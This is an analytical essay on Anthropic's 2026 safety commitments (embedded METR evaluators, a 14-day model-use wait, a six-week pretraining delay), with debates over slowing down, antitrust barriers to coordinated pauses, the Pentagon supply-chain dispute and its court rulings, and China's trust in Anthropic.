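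Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face.

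Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

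Accenture has a different conflict of interest. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR can inform the public, and it has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic's risk reporting. It also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know when they are seeing only part of the evidence. Anthropic can revoke METR's access, but a law could give evaluators a right to keep it.

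### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two further measures that Amodei announced on November 30. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

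Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

He would like the law to make every lab wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and all progress stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen a generation by about 12%, a 60-day wait by 50% and a 90-day wait by 75%.

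While a lab waits to use a new model, its staff carry on with the previous one, so the lab loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. If the new model makes research 20% faster, 14 days' work at the old speed would have taken 11.7 days at the new speed, so a 14-day wait sets the lab back 2.3 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets the lab back seven days.

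| Wait | Longest possible effect on a 120-day generation | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| 60 days | 50% | 8% | 25% |
| 90 days | 75% | 13% | 38% |

The two-week wait matters most when each model greatly speeds up research, which is when a slowdown would be most useful. But a lab can further reduce the effect by using the time for safety tests and product work it would have done anyway, or by making many small improvements and arguing that none of them advances the frontier.

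Lifland reports similar results from a more elaborate model. If Anthropic kept to 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the first would come about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

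Under the same model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start in January with better methods.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the competition but overstating the gain in safety. Anthropic can lose customers to a rival by releasing a model six weeks late, even if it later recovers most of the lost technical progress.

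There is also some doubt about whether the delay is real. In the discussion below *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the company's earlier schedule with how it used its chips in December.

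It is too early to judge whether rivals will copy the wait, because Anthropic announced it only days ago.

### Whether Anthropic should slow down more

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the offer is almost worthless. He supposes that a system nobody can control is six Claude generations away. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then delay that system by 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

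Lifland's objection is about China. Amodei implies that the right choices at home could make the risks "very small", and he says little about international coordination in his second essay. If Lifland's argument for a halt, described earlier, is right, a domestic slowdown won't be enough without an agreement with Beijing.

Mowshowitz doesn't share that objection. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. But he complains that even Anthropic's best safety practices are "still woefully inadequate", so speeding up the race to spread them makes little sense.

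The main reply is that a long pause by one company gives the lead to less careful developers. A reader in the LessWrong discussion illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 67% if it carries on and 60% if it stops.

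Stopping would then be worthwhile only if it improved the other labs' odds by seven percentage points, either by easing the race or by alarming governments into action. Häggström's side believes a leading lab's closure would do this. Nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence either way. The 20-point gap between Anthropic and its rivals is just as uncertain, and staff at other labs might well give their own lab the better odds.

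Anthropic could also take a middle course by adopting the 60-day wait now and accepting second place for a while. Amodei concedes that a company that isn't in the lead can still draw others towards better practices, though less strongly. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, Anthropic would lose a couple of months of progress over several years, much less than it would lose by stopping. The wait would also test whether rivals respond to a serious sacrifice.

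### Why labs can't simply agree on a pace

A joint slowdown would spare Anthropic that sacrifice, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back their next models for three months, a prosecutor could treat the agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict supply. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, a company can be fined $100 million or more, and its executives can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Customers could also sue for three times their losses.

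Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of American engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers couldn't replace that judgment with their own.

The risk depends on how labs coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could respond to dangerous test results, describes four versions:

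| Version | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure | Low, if each decides alone |
| Labs agree to pause under set conditions | High |
| Labs agree to pause if one shared auditor finds that any model fails | High, though the auditor's independence may help |
| The law requires labs to run tests and pause | Low, because they are obeying the law |

Common safety standards are easier to defend in court than a common timetable, since courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. The labs could probably agree legally on how to test a model for biological knowledge, but they probably couldn't agree to wait until June to release one.

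Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when national defence is at stake, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. In February 2026 the second Trump administration threatened to use another part of the same law against Anthropic.

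### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model.

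In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to the country and the second that it was essential, and Judge Rita Lin later held this contradiction against the government.

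Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Losing its military contract alone would have done Anthropic little harm. The July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was much more dangerous because many large companies sell something to the military. Anthropic has estimated its lost business at billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

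#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the case:

| | District court, San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court, Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Decision on the designation | Struck it down | Upheld it, 2–1 |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, they excluded it for refusing a contract term |
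| Wider bans | Blocked Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Not at issue |

Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. They had dropped their claim that Anthropic could secretly access a model after delivery, and had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.

The appeals court read the 2018 law broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the judges accepted that this could leave the military with a system that refused to work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

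Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that armed forces can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

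#### What the dispute means for a lab that slows down

Anthropic kept its two limits but didn't change what the military may do. Hegseth had told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A lab that refuses a use on its own therefore faces much the same problem as one that pauses on its own, because a less reluctant competitor can take its place.

Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a lab to build or release a model. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so its limits in such a case remain untested. But a government that wanted to race could do a slower lab serious financial harm without coercing it, by sending business to its rivals. The government can also hold a lab back, as it did in June when it blocked two Claude models. The US government has far more control over Anthropic's pace than Anthropic has over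 American policy.

### Whether Beijing could trust Anthropic as a broker

A broker has to convince both sides that it favours neither. Anthropic would find it very hard to convince China. It permitted American agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and China is an obvious target for both. Its limit on mass surveillance protects only Americans. Its objection to autonomous weapons is largely that Claude isn't reliable enough yet, so the objection could disappear as the models improve.

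Amodei also wants Washington to keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that he supports. A Chinese official could reasonably see a proposal from Anthropic to slow down as an attempt to protect the American lead, and Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay suggests that some already do.

The Pentagon dispute helps Anthropic's reputation a little by showing that the company is not just an arm of the state. Anthropic defied the US defence secretary and lost business over it. But it refused in the name of American democratic values, so its refusal doesn't make it neutral between the United States and China. The dispute also gave Beijing a reason to doubt any promise from Anthropic, since Washington could punish the company for keeping it.

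Chinese researchers can use Anthropic's evidence without trusting its motives. For example, a page from Fudan University in Shanghai summarises the company's report on self-improvement. Published tests are even more useful, because a Chinese lab can repeat them on its own models. A company's admissions of accidents are also fairly believable, since they embarrass the company.

The six-week delay is much harder for outsiders to believe. A developer in Beijing can't see Anthropic's training schedule, and the evaluators who can are mostly Americans whose findings Anthropic may redact. A team that included experts from a country both governments accept would be more convincing, though Washington might refuse to let foreigners into a leading American lab. The scientists who agreed on red lines in Beijing in 2024 are better placed to act as go-betweens, because their group includes prominent Chinese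 researchers and doesn't supply either country's armed forces.
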